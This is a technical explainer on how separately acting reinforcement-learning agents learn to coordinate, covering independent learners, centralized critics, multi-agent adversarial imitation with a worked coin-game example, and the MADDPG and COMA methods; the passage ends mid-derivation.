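# How separately acting agents learn to coordinate from joint expert data and centralized critics

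## Why agents that learn separately fail to coordinate, and the tools used to help them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment. Each agent often has to act using only its own observations, even though the outcome depends on what all of them do.

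Two robots are carrying a long beam across a warehouse. Each has a camera at its end and a force sensor in its grip, and neither receives the other's readings. Both get a reward when the beam arrives and a penalty when it falls. A pillar stands halfway across. The robots can pass it on the left or the right, but they must pick the same side.

### Markov games, joint policies and equilibria

The usual mathematical description of such a problem is the Markov game, in the form that Song, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, use. At each timestep the environment is in a state $s$, and each of $N$ agents picks an action $a_i$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ and pays agent $i$ a reward $r_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$. Agent $i$ tries to maximise its expected return, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t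 r_{i,t}]$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. Its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid s)$ is the probability that it takes action $a_i$ in state $s$. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_N \mid s) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)$$

The product means that, given the state, each agent draws its action independently of the others. If each robot tosses a coin to choose a side of the pillar, they end up on different sides half the time. They can reliably agree only if training has settled both on the same side, or if both react to something they can observe.

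The best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. A best response is the policy that earns an agent the most while the others keep theirs fixed, and a joint policy is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can earn more by changing its own policy alone. At the pillar, "both left" and "both right" are both equilibria. Two robots tossing fair coins are also in equilibrium, because neither side is better against a partner who goes left half the time. Yet they choose different sides half the time, so an equilibrium can be a poor outcome for every agent. Song and colleagues give two reasons why single-agent imitation methods do not carry over to groups. Several equilibria can exist, and the environment keeps changing from each agent's point of view.

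The standard model for teams with a common goal and limited views is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2026) defines it with a single reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ for the whole team, where $s$ is the state and $\mathbf{a}$ is all agents' actions. No agent has access to the state. Each receives a local observation $o_i$ and acts on $h_i$, the history of its own past actions and observations, so its policy is $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. Many methods shorten the history to the latest observation, but Amato notes that such policies can be arbitrarily worse than policies with a memory.

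The limited views also make the problem much harder to solve exactly. With a finite horizon, a single decision-maker who observes the full state can find the best policy in polynomial time, while finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP takes essentially doubly exponential time in the worst case. In practice, researchers look for good joint policies by learning.

### What goes wrong when each agent learns alone

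The simplest way to train a team is to run an ordinary single-agent algorithm on each member. Each agent, called an independent learner, updates its own policy from its own experience and treats its teammates as part of the environment. This causes problems because the teammates are learning too.

Suppose that choosing the same side at the pillar gives a reward of 1 and choosing different sides gives 0. While robot B goes left 80% of the time, going left is worth 0.8 to robot A. If B goes left only 30% of the time later in training, going left is worth 0.3 to A, even though nothing in the warehouse has changed. This problem is called non-stationarity, because the rewards and transitions that A experiences drift as B's policy changes. Amato formalizes this for independent Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action. Each agent learns an average over whatever its teammates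 did during training. The proofs that single-agent Q-learning converges no longer apply, because they assume a fixed environment.

Even stable values would not always be enough. If B is as likely to go left as right, left and right have the same value for A, and the same holds for B. The agents would need a table of joint values, with one entry for each pair of actions, to see that left-left and right-right beat the mixed pairs. Amato uses a similar example to show that agents with correct individual values can still fail to pick matching actions.

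*Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) lists another weakness of independent learners: they cannot always tell a teammate's experiments from chance in the environment. If B tries a random side step and the beam drops, A's data look the same as if the floor were slippery.

Researchers have tried to slow the drift by changing when agents learn. *Dealing With Non-stationarity in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares simultaneous independent learning with sequential learning, in which agents take turns, and with a scheme in which they learn at different speeds. Agents that take turns can reach a local optimum, as Amato explains, but they need some way to know whose turn it is.

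Many algorithms store past experience in a buffer and learn from random samples of it. When each agent samples its own buffer separately, A may be learning from one trial while B learns from another, and early experiments with this arrangement did worse than learning without a buffer. Amato describes another remedy, which is to index every buffer by episode and timestep and have all agents draw the same entries. Each agent still reads only its own part of the record, but all the agents learn from the same timesteps.

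The second basic difficulty is credit assignment. A shared reward measures the team's performance but not each member's contribution to it. If B stumbles and the beam falls, A receives the same penalty, and the update makes A less likely to repeat a good step. This effect should average out over enough trials, but a larger team needs more of them because each additional teammate adds noise to the reward A learns from.

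Independent learners don't always fail. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested independent proximal policy optimization (PPO) on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark in which separate agents each control one unit of a small army fighting the game's built-in opponent. PPO clips each update so that the policy cannot change much at once. On the corridor map, independent PPO had a median win rate of 80 percent after 10 million steps. The published figure was 0 percent for MAPPO, a version of PPO whose critic takes in information from the whole team. On another hard map, the rates were 60 percent for independent PPO and about 9 percent for MAPPO. Both methods won nearly every game on two easy maps.

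Clipping seems to matter a great deal. Without it, the independent agents did poorly on all six maps tested, and lowering the learning rate did not make up for its absence. The paper's preferred explanation, which is plausible, is that clipping suppresses sudden policy changes that would disrupt a teammate's learning.

The result has limits, partly because the agents shared network weights during training, which Amato counts as a centralized component. *Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports the opposite result with a different algorithm on the same benchmark, where the separately trained version learned much more slowly and never became good. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also suggest that StarCraft fights may make coordination easier, because a difficult simultaneous choice can become a sequence of easier ones. The same would be true for the robots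 if A could feel the beam pull to the left a few steps before the pillar, but not if both had to commit at the same instant.

### Actors, critics and centralized training

Many of the systems that try to repair these faults are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy itself. The critic is a second learned function that estimates how much return will follow from an action, and its estimates tell the actor which way to change. For agent $i$, whose policy has adjustable parameters $\psi_i$, the rule is the policy gradient:

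$$\nabla_{\psi_i} J = \mathbb{E}\left[\, Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \, \nabla_{\psi_i} \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i) \,\right]$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected return, $\mathbf{h}$ and $\mathbf{a}$ are the histories and actions of all agents, and $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ is the expected return after the agents take those actions given those histories. The gradient of the logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes action $a_i$ more likely. The larger $Q$ is, the further the update moves the parameters in that direction. The critic learns $Q$ by reducing the difference between its estimate at one timestep and the reward received plus its discounted estimate at the next.

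The formula above uses a centralized critic, which takes all agents' histories and actions as input. An independent learner uses a local critic, $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, instead. In both cases the actor $\pi_i$ uses only agent $i$'s own history, so the critic is not needed after training. With a centralized critic, engineers train the team in a simulator or laboratory where everyone's information is available, then run each agent on its own observations. This is centralized training, decentralized execution (CTDE), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the dominant paradigm for cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning.

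A centralized critic can also help assign credit. If $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$ alone weights robot A's policy update, A is still penalized when robot B stumbles. But the critic can also estimate what would have happened if A had acted differently and B had still stumbled. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) describes how COMA subtracts the average of these estimates over A's possible actions from $Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})$, so that the difference reflects A's own choice. The difference is close to zero if the beam would have fallen whatever A did.

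CTDE removes only part of the non-stationarity during training. Once the critic's inputs include B's action, the immediate reward no longer shifts with B's policy. The value of later steps still depends on how B will behave, so the critic has to keep revising its estimates while B learns. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* makes the usual claim that CTDE resolves non-stationarity during training, which is too strong.

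According to Amato, actor-critic methods with centralized critics and those with local critics are theoretically the same under mild assumptions. This is because an accurate local critic gives the centralized critic's value averaged over what the teammates may have observed and done, and the policy gradient takes that average anyway. In experiments the two often perform alike, and the centralized ones are sometimes worse. A centralized critic can still help the estimates form faster or more steadily, but on this account it does not lead the actors to better coordination than an accurate local critic would.

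The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent has five possible actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and sixteen have about 150 billion, before counting observations. A neural network does not need a separate entry for each combination, but it has to generalise across them from limited data.

### Learning from demonstrations

All of this assumes that somebody has written down a reward. For many tasks, a good reward is hard to write, and recording an expert is easier. Each recorded trajectory of expert behaviour is a demonstration, and imitation learning is the problem of learning a policy from demonstrations.

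Behavioural cloning fits a policy to the recordings by supervised learning, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as the correct outputs. Its weakness is that the policy's actions determine which states it reaches next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains that one mistake can take the learner to states the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow and makes further mistakes. A policy that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states can make up to $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes in an episode of $T$ steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the policy would average 0.1 mistakes per episode if no mistake led to others, but the bound allows 10. On some problems, the number of mistakes does grow with the square of the episode length.

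DAgger, the remedy proposed by Ross and colleagues, lets the learner act, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the states it reached, and retrains on the enlarged data. This reduces the growth in error to roughly linear where an expert could recover from a mistake within a few steps, but it may not help where recovery is impossible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert. The robots cannot recover from dropping the beam, for example. Having two robots also adds a second source of drift. When a small error by A tilts the beam, B meets a force that appears in none of its recordings, even though B has made no mistake.

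Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) takes a different route. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, start from the visitation distribution, which records how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. For a single agent, each such distribution belongs to exactly one policy, so a learner that matches the expert's distribution has recovered the expert's policy. GAIL trains a discriminator $D(s,a)$, a classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, to tell expert behaviour from the learner's, while the learner tries to make the two indistinguishable:

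$$\min_{\pi} \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi}\big[\log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_E}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

In this version $D$ is high for the expert $\pi_E$ and low for the learner $\pi$; Ho and Ermon wrote it with the labels reversed. The last term rewards randomness in the policy, with a weight $\lambda$ that they set to zero in most of their experiments. Training alternates between three steps:

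1. The learner acts in the environment and records its own trajectories.
2. The discriminator takes a gradient step towards separating these from the demonstrations.
3. The learner takes a reinforcement learning step with $-\log(1 - D(s,a))$ as its reward.

If the expert takes an action in some state three times as often as the learner does, the best possible discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is about 1.39. If the learner takes it three times as often as the expert, the output is 0.25 and the reward is about 0.29. The learner shifts towards actions it takes less often than the expert until, ideally, the output is 0.5 everywhere. The comparison uses states that the learner reaches, so a policy that leaves the recorded paths receives low rewards there, a signal that behavioural cloning does not provide.

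Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder physics-based ones, it almost always reached at least 70 percent of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, it equalled the expert, while behavioural cloning never passed 60 percent. Cloning did better on one task, moving a simple arm to a target, where it needed fewer demonstrations. GAIL also needed a lot of interaction with the environment, about as much as the experts had needed to learn from the true reward. It became the model for much later work, and *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* (2024) calls it the best-known method of its kind.

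### From one imitator to a team

Expert demonstrations can show a team which equilibrium to choose when the reward function leaves several open. A reward for passing the pillar allows both equilibria, but recordings of an expert pair that always goes left identify which one to follow. Song and colleagues extended GAIL to Markov games by giving every agent its own discriminator. The designer must then choose what each discriminator takes as input. A joint discriminator receives the observations and actions of all agents, so it can detect when A goes left while B goes right. Its input grows with the team, as a centralized critic's does.

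A local discriminator receives one agent's observations and actions, so it can compare only marginal distributions, which describe how often that agent observes and does each thing, regardless of what the others are doing. *DM²* (Wang, Durugkar and colleagues, 2022) warns that an agent that adjusts itself to its own expert's record may make no real progress, because its teammates could be changing their behaviour at the same time.

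Jeon, Barde and colleagues (2020) introduced the imitation method MA-DAAC in *Scalable Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Actor-Attention-Critic* and argued that local discriminators can still be enough. They attributed coordination to centralized critics and to joint expert samples, which keep together what all the experts observed and did at the same timestep. With these in place, they argued, each discriminator can take just one agent's local experience as input, which makes that input much smaller and lets training scale to larger teams.

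## A two-agent game that shows what same-timestep expert samples can teach

Jeon and colleagues are right that joint expert samples contain "information about how to coordinate at the specific time step". A game small enough to solve by hand shows whether a discriminator whose input is only one agent's behaviour can extract that information. The derivation is our own and starts from the loss they published.

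Two agents each choose left (L) or right (R) once, at the same time. The game keeps the choice at the warehouse pillar but removes the beam, cameras and force sensors. The experts both go left if a shared coin lands heads and both go right if it lands tails, so their recordings contain (L, L) half the time and (R, R) half the time. The recordings don't include the coin flip, and the learners observe nothing, so each learner's policy is just a probability of going left.

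Training adjusts the discriminators to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learners}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log(1-D_i)\Big]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{experts}}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log D_i\Big]$$

and agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i = \log D_i - \log(1-D_i)$. This is zero when $D_i$ is 1/2, positive above that and negative below it. Besides current observations and actions, these discriminators take in the next observations. Song and colleagues had earlier used a similar sum over agents, with the labels reversed.

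### Local discriminators compare each agent only with its own expert

In this game, a local discriminator has a single input, the action $a_i$. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the loss splits into one part per agent:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim \pi_i}\big[\log(1-D_i(a_i))\big]+\mathbb{E}_{a_i\sim p^E_i}\big[\log D_i(a_i)\big]\Big)$$

Here $p^E_i$ is expert $i$'s marginal distribution. The formula doesn't depend on which actions occurred together. If the recordings are shuffled so that expert 1's action from one trial is paired with expert 2's action from another, each expert's list still has the same number of lefts and rights. The loss over the whole dataset therefore doesn't change, and neither does the expected gradient from a random batch.

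Pairing does affect the noise. Jeon and colleagues used batches of 1,000 samples, in which the share of lefts would typically differ from one half by about 1.6 percentage points. With same-timestep samples, it differs in the same direction for both experts, so the batch pushes both discriminators slightly towards the same side, but the next batch is as likely to push them the other way.

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, proved that the best discriminator against a fixed learner is

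$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_\pi(x)}$$

where $p_E(x)$ and $p_\pi(x)$ are the frequencies with which the expert and the learner produce the input $x$. If each learner tosses its own coin, it goes left as often as its expert does. Both discriminators output 1/2 for both actions, and every reward is zero. The imitation is perfect by this measure, yet the agents choose different sides half the time.

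Local discriminators can even undo coordination. Two learners that each go left 90% of the time choose different sides in only 18% of trials. But each goes left more often than its expert, so going left earns a reward of about −0.59 and going right about 1.61. These rewards move both agents back towards the experts' 50/50 split, where they choose different sides in 50% of trials.

Behavioural cloning has the same weakness. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning with Copulas* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) shows that cloning a team with independent policies is equivalent to cloning each member separately. *AlberDICE* (Matsunaga, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents succeed only if they choose different letters. The expert data contain (A, B) and (B, A), but the cloned agents each choose A or B with equal probability, so they also produce (A, A) and (B, B).

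### What a joint discriminator can detect

A joint discriminator receives both actions at once. The table gives its best outputs when the learners toss separate coins.

| Actions | Experts, same timestep | Experts, shuffled | Learners | $D$, same timestep | $D$, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, L | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| R, R | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| L, R | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |
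| R, L | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/2 |

With same-timestep samples, a matching pair earns a reward of $\log 2$, about 0.69. The formula gives minus infinity for a mismatch. A real network would output a small number rather than exactly zero, and an output of 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6. Shuffling the expert timesteps removes this signal, because mismatches then appear in the expert data as often as matches.

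Even the intact signal does not guarantee coordination. While agent 2 goes left exactly half the time, agent 1 matches it equally often by going left or right. A small bias towards one side breaks the tie, but the reward formula determines whether that bias grows or shrinks. Suppose both agents go left 55% of the time and the discriminator has adjusted to this. Under the reward that Jeon and colleagues use, with a discriminator output of 0.01 for mismatches, left earns −1.79 on average and right earns −2.12, so the bias grows until both agents always go left. Under GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, mismatches are not penalized, and (R, R) earns more than (L, L) because the learners produce it less often. Right then earns 0.56 on average and left earns 0.54, so the agents move back towards 50/50.

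Two agents that always go left never mismatch, but they reproduce only half of the experts' behaviour. Without a shared signal, they cannot reproduce all of it, because no pair of independent policies gives (L, L) and (R, R) half the time each. *Making two action heads agree* (2026), which examines separately trained branches of a policy, warns that a low mismatch rate can occur because the branches have collapsed onto a single option. It therefore compares the observed rate with the rate that independent choices would give. For two agents that always go left, both rates are zero, so the comparison gives no evidence that either agent's choice depends on the other's.

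### Giving every agent the coin

If each agent now observes the coin, both in the recordings and when it acts, its local discriminator receives the coin and that agent's action. The experts produce "heads, left" and "tails, right" half the time each, while learners that ignore the coin produce all four combinations equally often. The best discriminator therefore outputs 2/3 when an agent follows the coin and 0 when it doesn't. On heads, left gets a higher reward than right whatever the partner does, so neither agent has to choose between equally rewarded actions. Each agent learns to follow the coin from its own recordings, so their actions always match.

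Shuffling one expert's timesteps against the other's does no harm here, as long as each observation stays with the action that followed it.

Research on planning for teams calls such a coin a correlation device. *Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs* (2012) describes it as a coin toss before each action, whose outcome both agents see. In an example from *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014), two agents without memory lose $R/2$ per step on average if they randomise separately. Their average reward rises to zero if a shared signal determines whether both play A or both play B. The agents need not communicate while acting, because their designer can generate the random numbers beforehand. That paper also proves that agents with enough extra memory don't need the device. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*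 (2026) uses a version in which all agents compute the same random signal from a public source at each step and each adds private noise.

Wang, Yu and colleagues' method draws one joint sample for the whole team, which has the effect of a shared coin. They point out that in methods that condition each agent's action on a prediction of the others' actions, every agent draws its own prediction. In the coin game, two such predictions would agree only half the time, so predicting the partner's action is not a substitute for a shared coin.

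The coin must also be connected to the experts' actions. If the learners receive a new coin that had no influence on the experts, the data pair heads with left as often as with right. Local discriminators then favour agents that ignore the coin. *Making two action heads agree* reports a similar result for generative policies, which learn to ignore a shared variable if it isn't used to construct the training examples or targets.

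In physical tasks, a teammate's first movements can serve as the coin. *MIMIC-D* (Dong, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) trained two simulated agents to swap places around an obstacle. The policies were diffusion models, which turn random noise into a planned path, and the demonstrations covered six ways to swap in equal numbers. When each agent observed only its own position, the agents collided with each other in 52 of 100 runs. When each also observed the other's position, this fell to 12. The agents that could not see each other still reproduced the individual paths about as well, with distances from the expert paths of 1.20 and 1.74, compared with 1.50 and 1.24 for the agents that could.

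The extra observation is a more likely cause of the coordination than joint training with a shared loss, to which Dong and colleagues partly attribute it. That loss is a sum of separate terms, each involving only one agent's parameters, and the agents that could not see each other trained with the same kind of sum. In a test with real robots, two arms had to carry a basket around an obstacle. They first tried to move in opposite directions, then chose the same side after replanning, and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. The method can still fail in highly symmetric settings, where the agents may choose incompatible paths.

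### When a collision reveals the mismatch

The next version of the game again has no coin, but a mismatch now causes a collision, which appears in both agents' next observations. The experts never collide, while learners that choose their actions independently and uniformly at random collide half the time. A local discriminator now receives an agent's action and whether a collision followed. "Left, no collision" makes up half of the expert's record and a quarter of the learner's, so the output is 2/3 and the reward is $\log 2$. "Left, collision" never occurs in the expert's record, so the output is 0 and the penalty is large.

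These numbers match the joint discriminator's because, with two agents and two actions, an agent's own action and whether a collision occurred identify the partner's action exactly. The tie at 50/50 and the effect of the reward formula are also the same. But the expert timesteps no longer need to be aligned, because each expert's record already shows that its choices led to no collision.

Song and colleagues write that local discriminators "interact indirectly via the environment". This interaction cannot help the agents in the original game, where the environment returns nothing to them, but it helps here because a mismatch changes what each agent observes next. The evidence would be weaker in a larger team. An agent might be able to tell from a jolt in the beam that somebody had gone the wrong way, but not who, and a mismatch between two distant teammates might not affect a third agent's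 observations.

A comparison in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) fits this account. Independent policies were trained with discriminators that received either one agent's action or all agents' actions. In a task where three agents had to reach three landmarks without colliding, the average gap from the experts' reward was 7.6 with individual actions and 6.9 with joint actions, a small difference given the spread between runs. Random agents had a gap of 322. Joint actions would add little if the agents' observations already reflected what their partners did, though the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

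### What a centralized critic can and cannot add

Return to the original game, with no coin, no visible collisions and local discriminators. Once both learners go left half the time, every action earns zero. A centralized critic takes in both actions and correctly estimates that

$$Q(L,L)=Q(L,R)=Q(R,L)=Q(R,R)=0$$

The critic has the information to distinguish matches from mismatches, but it learns to value them equally because they earn the same reward. The policy gradient multiplies each update by $Q$, so it does not favor matching.

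The same problem exists before the rewards reach zero. Agent 1's reward depends only on its own action, so the critic's estimate of how much better left is than right does not change with agent 2's action. Adding the two agents' rewards would not help, because the total $r_1(a_1)+r_2(a_2)$ still contains no term that depends on both actions.

In Jeon and colleagues' algorithm, the critic learns from the learners' stored experience and the rewards that the discriminators assign to that experience. The expert samples appear only in the discriminators' loss, so if local discriminators discard the pairing between the experts' actions, the critic cannot recover it.

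A critic becomes useful when the reward depends on coordination. Suppose the agents collide several steps after choosing their sides. The discriminator penalises the step at which the collision becomes visible, and the critic has to connect that penalty with the earlier choices. A centralized critic can link the penalty to the agents' combined actions, so it may learn the connection faster or more steadily than a local critic.

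### Conditions for learning coordination from one agent's record

Local discriminators can be enough if each expert chose its action using only what the corresponding learner can observe, plus private chance. Dividing the frequency of an observation and action together by the frequency of the observation gives the policy:

$$\pi_i(a_i\mid o_i)=\frac{p_i(o_i,a_i)}{p_i(o_i)}$$

Therefore, if a learner's policy depends on its current observation and the learner's marginal distribution equals its expert's, the learner has copied that expert's policy for every observation the expert encountered. If all the learners do this, the team behaves as the expert team did. *Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) proves a related result for agents that all observe the full state and act independently. For these agents, matching how often each pair of state and joint action occurs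 fixes the policies in every state that the experts visited. Neither result covers the original coin game, because the experts used a coin that the learners cannot observe.

The experiments by Jeon and colleagues meet the condition. Each expert acted on its own observations and always took its most probable action, so the team shared no hidden source of randomness. Good results with local discriminators in those tests are therefore not evidence that same-timestep sampling taught the agents to coordinate.

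When the experts did rely on a hidden signal, local discriminators can still teach coordination if their inputs reveal failures. Jeon and colleagues describe a task in which a speaker that cannot move tells a listener which landmark to reach. The speaker observes only the landmark's colour, which stays the same throughout the episode, so a local discriminator that leaves out actions cannot distinguish a correct message from a wrong one. If it includes the message, it can compare the message with the colour, which has the same role as the visible coin. Bergerault and colleagues construct a cooperative game in which matching and mismatched actions lead to identical state frequencies, although one policy earns 2/3 per step and the other loses 1. A discriminator that received only states could not distinguish the two policies.

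If the signal is hidden and failures leave no trace, the agents cannot learn to match from local discriminators, even with a centralized critic. A joint discriminator can supply the missing preference for matching, but only if the expert samples are aligned by timestep. Local discriminators need each expert's observations, actions and next observations kept together, but not aligned with those of other experts. A centralized critic needs aligned samples of the learners' behaviour, not the experts'.

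Alignment is also different from compatibility, which matters for the DM² experiments on concurrently sampled demonstrations. Demonstrations from different episodes can work well if the experts follow the same convention. But if expert 1 comes from a team that always goes left and expert 2 from a team that always goes right, learners that copy their own experts perfectly will always choose different sides.

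## Critics that see every agent: MADDPG, COMA and later tests

The coin game was an unfair test of centralized critics because its rewards did not favor matching. A fairer test needs a reward that depends on coordination. Two 2017 methods, MADDPG and COMA, made centralized critics popular for such tasks, and both beat local critics in their original experiments.

### MADDPG: one centralized critic per agent

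*Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which extends DDPG, a single-agent method for continuous actions such as speeds and steering angles. Each agent $i$ has an actor $\mu_i(o_i)$ that outputs a single action for each observation, not a set of probabilities. It also has a critic $Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, where $x$ contains every agent's observation and possibly more information about the state. Since each agent has its own critic, the agents can have different or even conflicting rewards.

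Training repeats these steps:

1. Every agent acts on its own observation and adds random noise to its action in order to explore.
2. The program stores $x$, all the actions, all the rewards and the next observations $x'$ as one joint record in a replay buffer.
3. For each agent, it draws a random batch of joint records and moves that agent's critic towards a target value.
4. It changes the agent's actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

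The target for agent $i$'s critic is

$$y_i = r_i + \gamma\, \bar{Q}_i(x', \bar{a}_1, \dots, \bar{a}_N), \qquad \bar{a}_k = \bar{\mu}_k(o'_k)$$

The bars mark slowly changing copies of the critics and actors, which keep the target from jumping after every update. In the original experiments, each copy moved 1% of the way towards the current network at a time. The critic learns by reducing $(Q_i - y_i)^2$, and the actor then follows this gradient:

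$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(x, a_1, \dots, a_N)\big|_{a_i=\mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

The second factor is the slope of the critic's estimate as agent $i$'s action changes and the other actions stay fixed. The first factor converts that slope into a change in the actor's parameters $\theta_i$. Suppose the two robots choose sideways positions $a_1$ and $a_2$, and the critic estimates the return as $-(a_1-a_2)^2$. If robot A is at 0.2 and robot B is at 0.6, the slope for A is $-2(0.2-0.6)=0.8$, so the update moves A's position towards B's.

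This calculation takes B's position from the replay buffer. If B's policy has changed since that position was stored, A adjusts to where B used to be. Amato describes a later method, FACMAC, that takes the teammates' actions from their current policies instead.

The main argument for MADDPG concerns non-stationarity. Once the critic's input includes all the actions, the probability of the next state no longer depends on anyone's policy:

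$$P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N, \pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = P(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$$

Old records therefore remain valid evidence of what a joint action leads to, and the target in step 3 uses the actions the agents would take next under recent policies. A local critic's old records can become invalid because they leave out what the teammates did.

Lowe and colleagues tested MADDPG on small simulated tasks, including the one in which a speaker tells a listener which landmark to reach. After 25,000 training episodes, the listener reached the right landmark in 84.0% of episodes with MADDPG and 32.0% with DDPG, which has local critics. With four other single-agent methods, the rate was between 14% and 25%. With these methods, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and stand in the middle of the landmarks.

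The gain was smaller in a navigation task where agents spread out over several landmarks. With three agents, MADDPG averaged 0.209 collisions per episode, 44% fewer than DDPG's 0.375. With six agents, it averaged 1.366, 14% fewer than DDPG's 1.585. These averages come from only three training runs.

### COMA: comparing an action with the agent's alternatives

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, developed COMA at about the same time for teams with a shared reward. It trains one centralized critic for everyone and uses it to estimate how much each agent's own choice contributed. For agent $i$, the method holds the teammates' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ fixed, averages the critic's estimates over the actions that $i$ could have taken, and subtracts that average:

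$$A_i(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i}\pi_i(a'_i\mid h_i)\,Q(\mathbf{h}, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The subtracted average is called the counterfactual baseline. Suppose robot B has just stumbled, and the critic estimates a return of −10 if A takes a steady step and −12 if A hurries. A takes the steady step 75% of the time, so the baseline is −10.5. The steady step then scores +0.5 and the hurried one −1.5. Without the baseline, the steady step would have a weight of −10 and become less likely.

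Subtracting the baseline does not change the average update. The baseline $b$ does not depend on the action agent $i$ actually took, and the probabilities of its actions always add up to 1, so

$$\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)\,b = b\,\nabla\sum_{a_i}\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

COMA's critic takes the teammates' actions as input and outputs one value for each action of the agent being evaluated. A single pass through the network therefore produces all the action values needed to compute the baseline. This avoids having one output per joint action, which would be impractical. With five agents and five actions each, the critic has 5 outputs instead of 3,125.

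Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on StarCraft battles in which each unit could observe only enemies and allies within firing range. The table shows average win percentages. It reports the better of two variants for the local critics and for the centralized critics without the counterfactual baseline.

| Battle | Hand-written rule | Local critic | Centralized critic, no counterfactual baseline | COMA |
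|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons and 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

Centralized critics did better than local critics in every battle, and the counterfactual baseline added a further 4 to 10 points. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing teammates' actions and observations, because the critics also differed in other ways. The centralized critics received the global state, including the positions of units that no agent could see, and had their own networks. The local critics received only the actor's input and shared most of their layers with the actor.

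### Why the average update is the same with either critic

Lyu, Xiao and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of critic more cleanly in *Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Both kinds received histories of observations and actions, and they differed only in whose histories they received. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024) extended the analysis to critics that receive the state in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

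Their central result underlies Amato's view that the two kinds of critic are theoretically the same. It assumes that both critics have converged, meaning that their estimates are exact for the current policies. The local critic's value is then an average of the centralized critic's:

$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big]$$

The policy gradient multiplies the critic's value by $\nabla\log\pi_i(a_i\mid h_i)$, which depends only on agent $i$'s own history and action. That factor is constant while the teammates' part varies, so it can stay outside the inner average:

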